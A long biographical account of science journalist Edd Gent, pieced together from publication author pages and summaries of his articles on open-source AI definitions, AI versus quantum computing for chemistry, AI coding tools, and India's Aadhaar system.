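# Edd Gent: career as a freelance science and technology journalist

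## Education, training and the move to freelance work

Edd Gent is a British freelance science and technology journalist who lives in Bengaluru, India, and writes mainly about engineering, computing and biology. Gent has written for publications including MIT Technology Review, New Scientist, IEEE Spectrum, Live Science and Singularity Hub. No interview, published profile or personal website has come to light, so this account starts from the short biographies on publications' author pages, which freelancers normally supply themselves.

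### The biographies and the degree

The fullest account, *Edd Gent* on the American science news site Live Science, describes Gent as a British freelance science writer "now living in India", with a Bachelor of Arts degree in Politics and International Relations, and as an "NCTJ qualified senior reporter". The NCTJ is the National Council for the Training of Journalists, the British body that accredits journalism courses and sets professional exams for reporters. Space.com's *Edd Gent* gives the degree and the qualification in almost the same sentence but doesn't mention India. This does not count as a second confirmation, because the publisher Future owns both sites and whoever wrote the later text had probably seen the earlier one.

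Neither biography names a university, gives a graduation year or mentions formal training in science. The Live Science page lists his interests as "the wackier fringes of computer science, engineering, bioscience and science policy", and only science policy is obviously related to a politics degree. The Space.com page lists engineering, computing and biology.

Other publications leave out education. *You are looking at all articles by Edd Gent*, on SciDev.Net, which covers science in developing countries, describes him as a freelance writer in India with a particular interest in where engineering, computer science and biology overlap. Singularity Hub's biography is much the same. Tech Wire Asia's *Edd Gent* adds a city, Bangalore (the older name for Bengaluru), and two well-known clients, The Economist and the BBC. The biographies on Live Science, Space.com, SciDev.Net and Tech Wire Asia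 are undated. This matters most for the words "based in India", which were presumably true when written, but nobody outside those publications can tell when that was.

### What the NCTJ qualification implies

Reporters tend to earn senior status on the job, so Gent's is a more useful clue to the early career than the degree. NCTJ's *Reporter*, a job advertisement on the council's website, gives an idea of the setting. The reporter works in a Norwich newsroom, covers a district for a weekly paper, contributes to the regional daily, the Eastern Daily Press, and attends court cases and inquests. The employer offers "support to help you qualify as a senior reporter".

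Jason Noble, another journalist, took the same route. According to *Jason Noble*, a University of Suffolk staff biography, he became a trainee reporter with the newspaper group Archant in September 2014, working for the East Anglian Daily Times, the Ipswich Star and some weekly titles. He qualified almost two years later, when he passed the senior examinations in August 2016.

If Gent qualified in a similar way, a staff job in a British newsroom, quite possibly at a local paper, came before the science writing. This is an inference from one advertisement and one other person's career. Only the council's regulations for the years in question could settle whether candidates had to hold a newsroom job, and the year Gent qualified is unknown. Freelance work can also come before a staff job, as it did for Noble, who freelanced for Autosport and the Nottingham Post as a student before taking the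 trainee post.

The four undated biographies list no past employer, and no local-newspaper byline has surfaced. This is weak evidence about where Gent trained, because a trainee's court reports in a weekly paper can easily leave no lasting trace online, and Gent may have trained somewhere other than a newspaper.

### Engineering & Technology, 2015

The earliest dated byline found is for a four-page article in the March 2015 issue of Engineering & Technology, the membership magazine of Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology. The magazine's contents list gives the author as "E. Gent", and an index record for the article gives the full name, "Gent, Edd".

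By early 2015 Gent was already writing at length about computing for engineers. *AI: Fears of 'playing God'* (Gent, 2015) begins with the old wish to build something in humanity's own image, from the animated statues of Greek myth through the Golem of Jewish folklore to *Frankenstein*. It then discusses the film *Ex Machina*, in which the reclusive head of a web-search company tries to create a machine with human-level intelligence. The magazine's summary also covers the companies then competing in the field. Google had taken a particular interest in start-ups working on deep learning, a branch of machine learning suited to tasks such as recognising images and speech. Facebook had announced an AI laboratory in 2013, and IBM, Microsoft and Baidu were investing too. The summary attributes the warnings about a threat to humanity to other people, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon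 Musk, who had recently announced a donation for research into making AI safe.

It is unclear whether Gent was on the staff of Engineering & Technology. The magazine lists its writers by initial and surname only, and doesn't distinguish employees from outside contributors. In the March issue, T. Pultarova has two news stories and N. Smith has an interview and two shorter items. Gent's name appears once, which is consistent with either a freelance commission or a staff reporter's only signed feature that month. None of the four undated biographies mentions the magazine, which perhaps makes it slightly more likely that he was an outside contributor, though biographies this short leave out a great deal.

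### When the freelancing began

Within a few months Gent was writing for other publications. The oldest entry in MIT Technology Review's *Edd Gent* listing, dated 18 August 2015, is a short profile of Rahul Panicker, an engineer who had returned to India after graduate school with a new approach to helping premature babies. The profile was part of Innovators Under 35, the magazine's annual selection of young inventors and researchers.

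Gent probably began writing for Live Science at about the same time or a little earlier. The list of his Live Science stories is undated, but it includes one about an AI system that worked out how a freshwater flatworm regenerates parts of its body. Researchers at Tufts University published that result in June 2015, and news sites usually cover such findings within days.

Writing for three publications on both sides of the Atlantic in roughly six months looks much more like freelancing than a staff job. The summer of 2015 is therefore the latest plausible date for Gent's move to freelance work, although staff reporters sometimes sell articles elsewhere. The earliest date is harder to fix because it depends on whether Engineering & Technology employed Gent. If it did, the change came between the spring and summer of that year. If the March article was a freelance commission, Gent may have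 been working independently for some time before it.

### The move to India

Gent may have moved to India in the same period, but the evidence is weaker. The Live Science biography includes the phrases "now living in India" and "newly adopted home", so Gent had not been there long when it was written. If it dates from the first Live Science articles, the move happened in or shortly before 2015. However, publications revise these biographies, and this one could easily be a year or two newer than the oldest article it appears with. The profile of Panicker is consistent with an early move but doesn't prove one, since a reporter in Britain could have interviewed an Indian engineer by telephone.

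Later sources give firmer evidence that Gent was based in Bengaluru, but they don't establish the year of arrival. MIT Technology Review Italia's *Edd Gent* lists articles from June 2022, on how delivery apps were changing the way Indians buy food, and from 7 January 2026, on Nandan Nilekani, the creator of India's digital identity system, Aadhaar. The biographies are undated, but MIT Technology Review's own author line described Gent as a journalist based in Bengaluru in January 2026.

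### The Economist and the BBC

The Tech Wire Asia biography is the only source for the claim that Gent has written for The Economist and the BBC, and it gives no titles or dates for the work. The BBC's online features normally carry the writer's name, so a single one with Gent's byline would confirm that he wrote for the BBC. The Economist prints most of its articles without a byline, so a search by name might not find his work there, and confirmation would probably have to come from Gent or the paper's editors.

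## Regular writing for Singularity Hub and Live Science

By late 2024 Gent had written between 381 and 400 articles for Singularity Hub, a free science and technology news site. The range comes from the site's author page for Gent, which ran to 20 pages, with 20 articles on each full page.

### Close to one article a week

One page of the list covers 8 December 2017 to 21 May 2018, with an article every eight or nine days on average. Another covers 6 July to 16 November 2020, with an average of one a week. Both of those 2020 dates are Mondays, which would fit a weekly Monday slot, though the dates in between may be less regular. Keeping up that pace for more than four months looks like a standing arrangement with the editors, but it could also be a run of successful pitches. The list doesn't show who proposed the articles or what they paid.

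At one article a week, Gent would have taken about seven and a half years to write 381 to 400 articles. At the slower pace of 2017–18, it would have taken a little over nine. Counting back from late 2024, Gent's first piece for the site would fall between mid-2015 and mid-2017, not long after the earliest known work for Live Science and MIT Technology Review. This is a rough estimate based on only two of 20 pages, and a long break or an unusually busy year would change it.

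### The publisher and its subjects

Keith Kleiner founded Singularity Hub as an independent site in 2008. Singularity University, which also runs executive and start-up programmes, bought it in 2012 and still publishes it. According to Singularity University's *What is Singularity Hub?*, the site covers AI, biotechnology, robotics, computing, space, science and energy. The publisher groups much of this under "exponential technologies", which usually means technologies whose performance improves at an accelerating rate.

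Gent's stated interests fall well within that range, so the Singularity Hub list is a poor guide to his personal taste. A writer with quite different interests would have ended up with a similar list after several years of writing for the same editors.

The publisher also has a commercial reason to like hopeful coverage of new technology, since its other business depends on people wanting to learn about it. Singularity University says the site has kept its editorial integrity and that all articles except sponsored ones are independent of the organisation's views. Because this assurance comes from the owner, the site's articles are better evidence of its independence.

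Some of Gent's articles there deal with awkward questions about the labour and ethics of AI. One from December 2017 is about the hidden human workforce behind AI, one from November 2019 is about where the ethics of AI should come from, and one from July 2020 is about getting AI to make more ethical choices. The site was evidently willing to publish on these subjects as well as on new inventions, but three articles out of nearly 400 can't show how often it did so. They also don't establish what Gent thinks about AI, since a reporter can cover an ethical argument without sharing it.

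### From research news to explainers at Live Science

Gent's older Live Science work is mostly short news stories, each about a single piece of research. Besides the flatworm story, these cover a surgical robot arm modelled on octopus tentacles, an electronic component that imitates the connections between neurons, a fabric that draws power from sunlight and body movements, a gel that might lead to clothing that computes, and 4D-printed polymers that bend in response to heat and might be used in origami robots. The site's *Edd Gent* page also lists stories about a machine that solved captchas (the distorted text that websites use to tell people from bots), a 3D computer chip, and a study of whether skill matters as much as strength in animal fights.

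Of these nine stories, three are about computing hardware, two about AI and two about robotics. The other two are about the fabric and the animal fights. The sample is small, but its mix of subjects broadly fits the biographies. The animal fights story reflects Live Science's remit, which is broader than Singularity Hub's.

The one-line summaries of these stories are mostly cautious. The chip "could" make processors faster and more efficient, and skilled fighters "may" have an edge. The claim that the artificial synapse is the most faithful imitation yet is qualified with "researchers say". Editors often write or rewrite such summaries, so the caution may reflect the site's house style as much as Gent's own.

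Explainers replaced the news stories gradually. The piece listed directly above the captcha story is about a weapon that had been in the news the week before. Its summary includes a joke about readers running for the bomb shelter, followed by questions about what the weapon is and how it works. *What is suborbital flight? (And why do we care?)*, listed on Space.com's *Edd Gent* page, also uses a current event to teach some background. It refers to Jeff Bezos's first trip to space as still to come, so it appeared shortly before the flight of 20 July 2021.

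Live Science's *What is artificial superintelligence (ASI)?* is a later explainer that isn't tied to a particular event. Artificial superintelligence means AI that surpasses human intellectual ability in every area. Gent introduces the idea through the history of the field, explaining that AI research has traditionally tried to reproduce specific abilities of intelligent beings. Superintelligence is a much larger ambition, and readers need that contrast to see why it is treated as a separate subject.

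Gent leaves open whether such a system will ever exist. In the introduction, he writes about what will follow "if, and when" it emerges, and claims only that the implications for humanity would be enormous. He then turns to Tim Rocktäschel, a professor of AI at University College London and a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, who expects automated scientific discovery, much faster economic growth, longer lives and new kinds of entertainment. Rocktäschel also gives a general caution: "As with any significant technology in history, there is potential risk."

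That passage describes specific benefits but is not specific about the risk. Gent helps readers weigh Rocktäschel's optimism by naming his employer, a leading AI developer, and making clear that he was giving a personal opinion and not the company's position. The forecast is Rocktäschel's, so it would be a mistake to quote it as Gent's view of superintelligence.

### Republished articles

Some of Gent's Live Science pieces also appear on its sister site Space.com. A story about a Chinese proposal to study how to build a spacecraft nearly a mile long is listed on both Space.com and Scientific American's *Edd Gent* page, under nearly identical headlines.

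Anyone adding up Gent's articles across publications would therefore count some of them more than once. Republication also means that a byline doesn't prove a publication commissioned him. Scientific American ran the spacecraft story, but its editors may have taken the finished article from another publisher. The Singularity Hub total is less likely to include duplicates because it counts the entries on one site's list.

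## Features for MIT Technology Review, New Scientist and IEEE Spectrum

Gent's work for MIT Technology Review is better evidence of direct commissions than the republished news stories are. The contents page of *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026), the magazine's January/February print issue, lists two articles by Gent: a feature on AI coding tools, starting on page 46, and the profile of Nandan Nilekani, on page 74. Each could run to six pages before the next article begins. The masthead lists the magazine's own editors and reporters but not Gent, so he presumably wrote both as an outside contributor.

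### Seven articles in ten years

The author page at MIT Technology Review Italia lists five pieces by Gent:

- 7 July 2019: a simple online game that works as a "vaccine" against fake news by making players more sceptical
- 22 June 2022: fast grocery delivery in India
- 25 March 2024: the meaning of open-source AI
- 7 November 2024: AI as a rival to quantum computing
- 7 January 2026: the profile of Nilekani

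These could in principle be the dates of the translations. The Open Source Initiative's list of press coverage gives the same date for the open-source article, so that date, at least, is also the original's.

The Italian page omits the 2015 profile of Rahul Panicker and the feature on coding tools. Including them, there are seven articles in a little over ten years, though others may be missing. That is a far slower pace than at Singularity Hub, but features take much longer, and the one on coding tools drew on conversations with more than 30 people.

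### What counts as open-source AI

By March 2024 Meta and several other companies were describing AI models as open source, and Gent set out to find out what they meant. For ordinary software, the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit founded in 1998, maintains a widely accepted definition under which anyone may use, study, modify and share a program. A programmer needs only the source code to do this.

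An AI model is built from code, which defines its structure and runs its training, and training data, the text or images it learns from. Training produces the weights, the numbers that determine how the finished model responds. A company can publish the weights and keep the code and data to itself. In MIT Technology Review's *The tech industry can’t agree on what open-source AI means*, Gent writes that all the major AI companies had released models without the data used to train them.

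Even setting aside the question of data, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma did not meet the traditional definition of open-source software, because their licences restricted what people could do with them. Meta called Llama 2 "open source", while Google called Gemma only "open".

Training data is the hardest part of the dispute. Roman Shaposhnik, who runs the open-source AI company Ainekko, points out that developers were already adapting Llama 2 and sharing the results. They did this by fine-tuning, which partly retrains a finished model on a smaller set of data and doesn't require the original data. "Is it half-open? Is it ajar?" he asks. Zuzanna Warso, of the non-profit Open Future, replies that withholding something so important goes against the spirit of open source, and doubts that anyone can really study a model without knowing what data it was trained on.

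Shaposhnik and Warso are partly talking about different freedoms. Shaposhnik's evidence is convincing as far as it goes, but it is about modifying a model, while Warso's strongest point is about studying one. A researcher who wants to know whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data needs to know about that data, however easy the model is to adapt.

Gent also reports two proposed compromises. Shaposhnik suggests that companies release the part of their data that is already public, such as Wikipedia, so that others can build a rough equivalent. Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, would accept a full description of the data as the bare minimum. Aviya Skowron, of the research group EleutherAI, says even this could make developers nervous because it was unclear whether training on art and writing taken from the internet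 infringed copyright.

The article covers the companies' side in less detail. Meta's lawyer offers general support for the Initiative's work, and an OpenAI spokesperson says the company weighs benefits and risks before releasing powerful models. Neither Meta nor Google explains why it keeps its training data private, but Warso, a critic, gives commercial reasons. Good data is a competitive advantage, while an open model can attract outside developers to a company's products, as Google's release of Android did. The EU's AI Act also exempts some open-source projects from its stricter rules, so the open-source label had legal value.

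Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, questions how much a definition could achieve. Training a leading model takes vast amounts of data and computing power, and small companies would still lack both even if all the large ones published everything. Gent nevertheless ends with a warning from Luis Villa, a lawyer and co-founder of the software company Tidelift, that Mark Zuckerberg will tell everyone what "open" means if the open-source community can't agree. This fits the headline, which calls the disagreement a problem.

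Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who had worked at Hugging Face, objected to that headline in Interconnects' *We disagree on what open-source AI should mean*. He thought the article covered recent events well but that its title fed a "narrative against open-source AI". He argued that disagreement is a normal part of open source, which succeeds because groups with different motives take part. He cited two competing software libraries for training language models with human feedback. A colleague at Hugging Face told him that the rival library's success was no threat, and Hugging Face's own library eventually had more sustained use.

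The example shows that rival projects can coexist, which few people in Gent's article would deny. They worry about rival definitions. Villa, for instance, fears that incompatible licences would stop developers from combining each other's work. Lambert also proposes replacing the single word "openness" with three: disclosure of the details, accessibility of the tools, and availability of the model itself. By that standard, xAI's Grok, a 314-billion-parameter model released with almost no documentation, was available but offered little disclosure or accessibility. This useful refinement rather supports Gent's point that one label was covering very different things. Gent may not have written the headline.

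The Open Source Initiative published a new definition in August 2024 and a final version that October. For a system to qualify, its developer must release the weights and the code used to train and run it, and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data can stay private. That is close to the minimum Zacchiroli had described to Gent, and it disappointed people who wanted the data released. Users must also be free to use the system for any purpose, which rules out licences like Llama 2's. The Initiative can't stop companies from using the term more loosely, and Meta continued to call its Llama models open source.

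### Quantum computing and its rivals

Gent's work for IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, includes *Quantum Computing’s Hard, Cold Reality Check*, published on 22 December 2023. It presents the case of "a small but vocal set of prominent skeptics" who think that the quantum revolution is further off, and will be more limited, than many people have been led to believe. The summary in Slashdot's post *Quantum Computing Gets a 'Hard, Cold Reality Check'* calls the article a "takedown", which is a little misleading because Gent attributes the message to the sceptics. The same post mentions a Canadian security firm's warning that quantum computers could make current encryption useless as soon as 2025, which did not happen that year.

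In November 2024 Gent returned to the subject for MIT Technology Review with a narrower question, whether anyone will still need quantum computers, if they eventually work, for chemistry and materials science, where expectations are highest. The headline was "Why AI could eat quantum computing's lunch". The Quantum Insider's *Experts See a Technological Turf Battle Brewing* summarises the article at length before disputing it.

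Chemistry came to look like the most promising use of quantum computers partly because other uses had begun to look doubtful. Matthias Troyer, who leads Microsoft's quantum computing work, had co-written a paper arguing that slow hardware and difficulty handling large data sets would cancel out much of the expected advantage in database search and optimisation. Simulating molecules is different because molecules are themselves quantum systems. An exact description of *n* interacting particles, each with two possible states, can need 2ⁿ numbers. For 50 particles that is about a million billion, and each extra particle doubles it. A quantum computer could in principle represent these systems directly, as the physicist Richard Feynman suggested.

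AI offers two ways around the problem. The first starts from density functional theory, a standard method that uses the overall density of electrons instead of tracking every interaction between them. It gives good approximations for weakly correlated systems, in which the electrons influence each other fairly little, but it takes a lot of computing power for large ones. Researchers therefore run it on many small examples and train a neural network to predict the results. Meta built a data set from calculations on 118 million molecules, and such networks can now handle up to 100,000 atoms. "You can really do most of chemistry," says Alexandre Tkatchenko, a physicist at the University of Luxembourg.

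A network trained this way inherits the weaknesses of its training data, and density functional theory is unreliable for strongly correlated systems. These include high-temperature superconductors, which are among the materials quantum computing companies most want to simulate.

The second approach needs no such data. Giuseppe Carleo, a physicist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, and Troyer showed in 2017 that a neural network could represent the wave function, the mathematical object that describes a quantum system's state. The computer calculates the energy of the network's current guess, adjusts the network to lower it, and repeats. No guess can have a lower energy than the system's true lowest state, so a lower energy is always closer to the true value, and the computer can use the laws of physics instead of a training set to improve its guesses. The Quantum Insider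 compares this to AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

Carleo is the harshest, saying that quantum companies "will find out sooner or later that their investments are not justified". He helped invent the competing method, so he is well informed but hardly neutral. Frank Noé of Microsoft Research says only that the number of systems needing a quantum computer will be "much smaller". Antoine Georges of the Flatiron Institute doubts that machine learning will replace the other methods. The disagreement is mainly about whether the compressed description stays accurate for the hardest systems. Juan Carrasquilla of ETH Zurich adds that a good enough approximation may be all anyone needs in practice.

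Six days later, Baker (2024), who edits the trade publication Enter Quantum, called the article "viral" and noted the counter-argument that quantum computers might speed up AI and reduce its energy use. The Quantum Insider objected that the comparison assumes little progress in quantum hardware or algorithms, that any advance in AI might also help quantum computing, and that AI simulations have their own costs. The last objection is the most useful because those costs could be measured. The first is a reasonable argument for waiting, but it doesn't show that quantum computers will outperform AI.

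A more interesting reply, *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?*, appeared on Quantum Frontiers, the blog of Caltech's quantum information institute. It accepts that there may be no fundamental barrier to AI solving these problems, but suggests that the main obstacle is a shortage of accurate training data. Experiments are too slow and unreliable to supply it, so a quantum computer may be the only practical source. If so, the hardest cases would require both technologies, though the argument would weaken if the self-training networks keep improving.

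Quantum hardware has improved since Gent wrote. According to Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025), by December 2025 quantum devices could perform some tasks that the most powerful conventional supercomputers could not, and laboratories could run informative demonstrations of error correction. Google's quantum team, led by Hartmut Neven, counts error correction and the first verifiable quantum computation among its achievements, but neither amounts to beating AI at a useful problem in chemistry.

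A drug-related experiment described in the Science Museum's *From turbulence to treatments* is closer to the applications in Gent's article. It simulated a G-protein-coupled receptor, a type of molecular switch in cell membranes that about a third of approved drugs act on. The whole structure has more than a million atoms. The researchers split up the problem and used a 54-qubit quantum processor in Germany only for the electrons around the site where the drug attaches. The Quantum Insider expected this sort of division of labour. Using a quantum processor for one step doesn't show that a conventional computer would have done it less well.

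### AI coding tools

"The AI coding takeover", the feature in the 2026 print issue, is probably the print version of an article that Slashdot posted for discussion on 20 December 2025 under the title *Does AI Really Make Coders Faster?* The magazine's summary is about people with almost no technical knowledge producing software, while the passages on Slashdot are mostly about professionals.

Gent spoke to developers, executives, analysts and researchers, and found that the picture was "not as straightforward as it might seem". Some developers had lost their early enthusiasm as they ran into the tools' limitations, and a growing body of research suggested that the claimed productivity gains might be illusory. One developer felt that the tools had weakened his coding instincts. He also missed doing the work: "It's just not fun sitting there with my work being done for me."

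Similarly, the studies covered in Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* found that developers using AI released more software but also worked longer hours and fixed more problems after release. They may have produced no more per hour, which would explain how companies and their programmers could form opposite impressions of the same tools.

The feature is also a year old, which is a long time in this field. Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced* describes how tools that once completed a line of code can now take a written request, work across many files, run the code, write tests and correct their own errors until the program works. Any study Gent could cite in December 2025 tested earlier tools, so its productivity figures shouldn't be applied to current ones.

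### The profile of Nandan Nilekani

Nilekani co-founded the software company Infosys and later led the government agency that built Aadhaar, which gives each resident of India a 12-digit number linked to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. More than a billion people have one. The profile's headline is "The man who made India digital isn't done yet", and in its summary MIT Technology Review says he is now "thinking of ways to digitize the world".

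The summary describes Aadhaar as "pervasive" but omits the serious objections to it. Privacy campaigners argue that using a single number for banking, tax and welfare makes it easier to track people and makes any leak more harmful. In 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld the system for welfare and income tax but struck down the provision that let private companies demand it. The other main criticism is that the system can exclude people from welfare. Manual labourers and older people often have worn fingerprints, and they can be refused subsidised food they are entitled to when a scanner fails to recognise them or the connection drops.

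Both criticisms matter more if Nilekani takes the model abroad. A country that copies Aadhaar has to decide who may demand the number and what happens to a person whose scan fails. India settled some of these questions only after years of litigation.

Reporting from Bengaluru helps with this story because Infosys has its headquarters there. The delivery company Swiggy is also based in the city, which may have helped with the 2022 article. Being there makes it easier to meet the people who build these systems, but helps less with meeting the people Aadhaar has failed, many of whom live in poor, distant rural districts.

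### New Scientist

The evidence that Gent has written for New Scientist comes from his biographies, which name the magazine as a client but give no titles, dates or subjects. They also name IEEE Spectrum, and the 2023 quantum article confirms that he has written for it, but one article can't show for how long.
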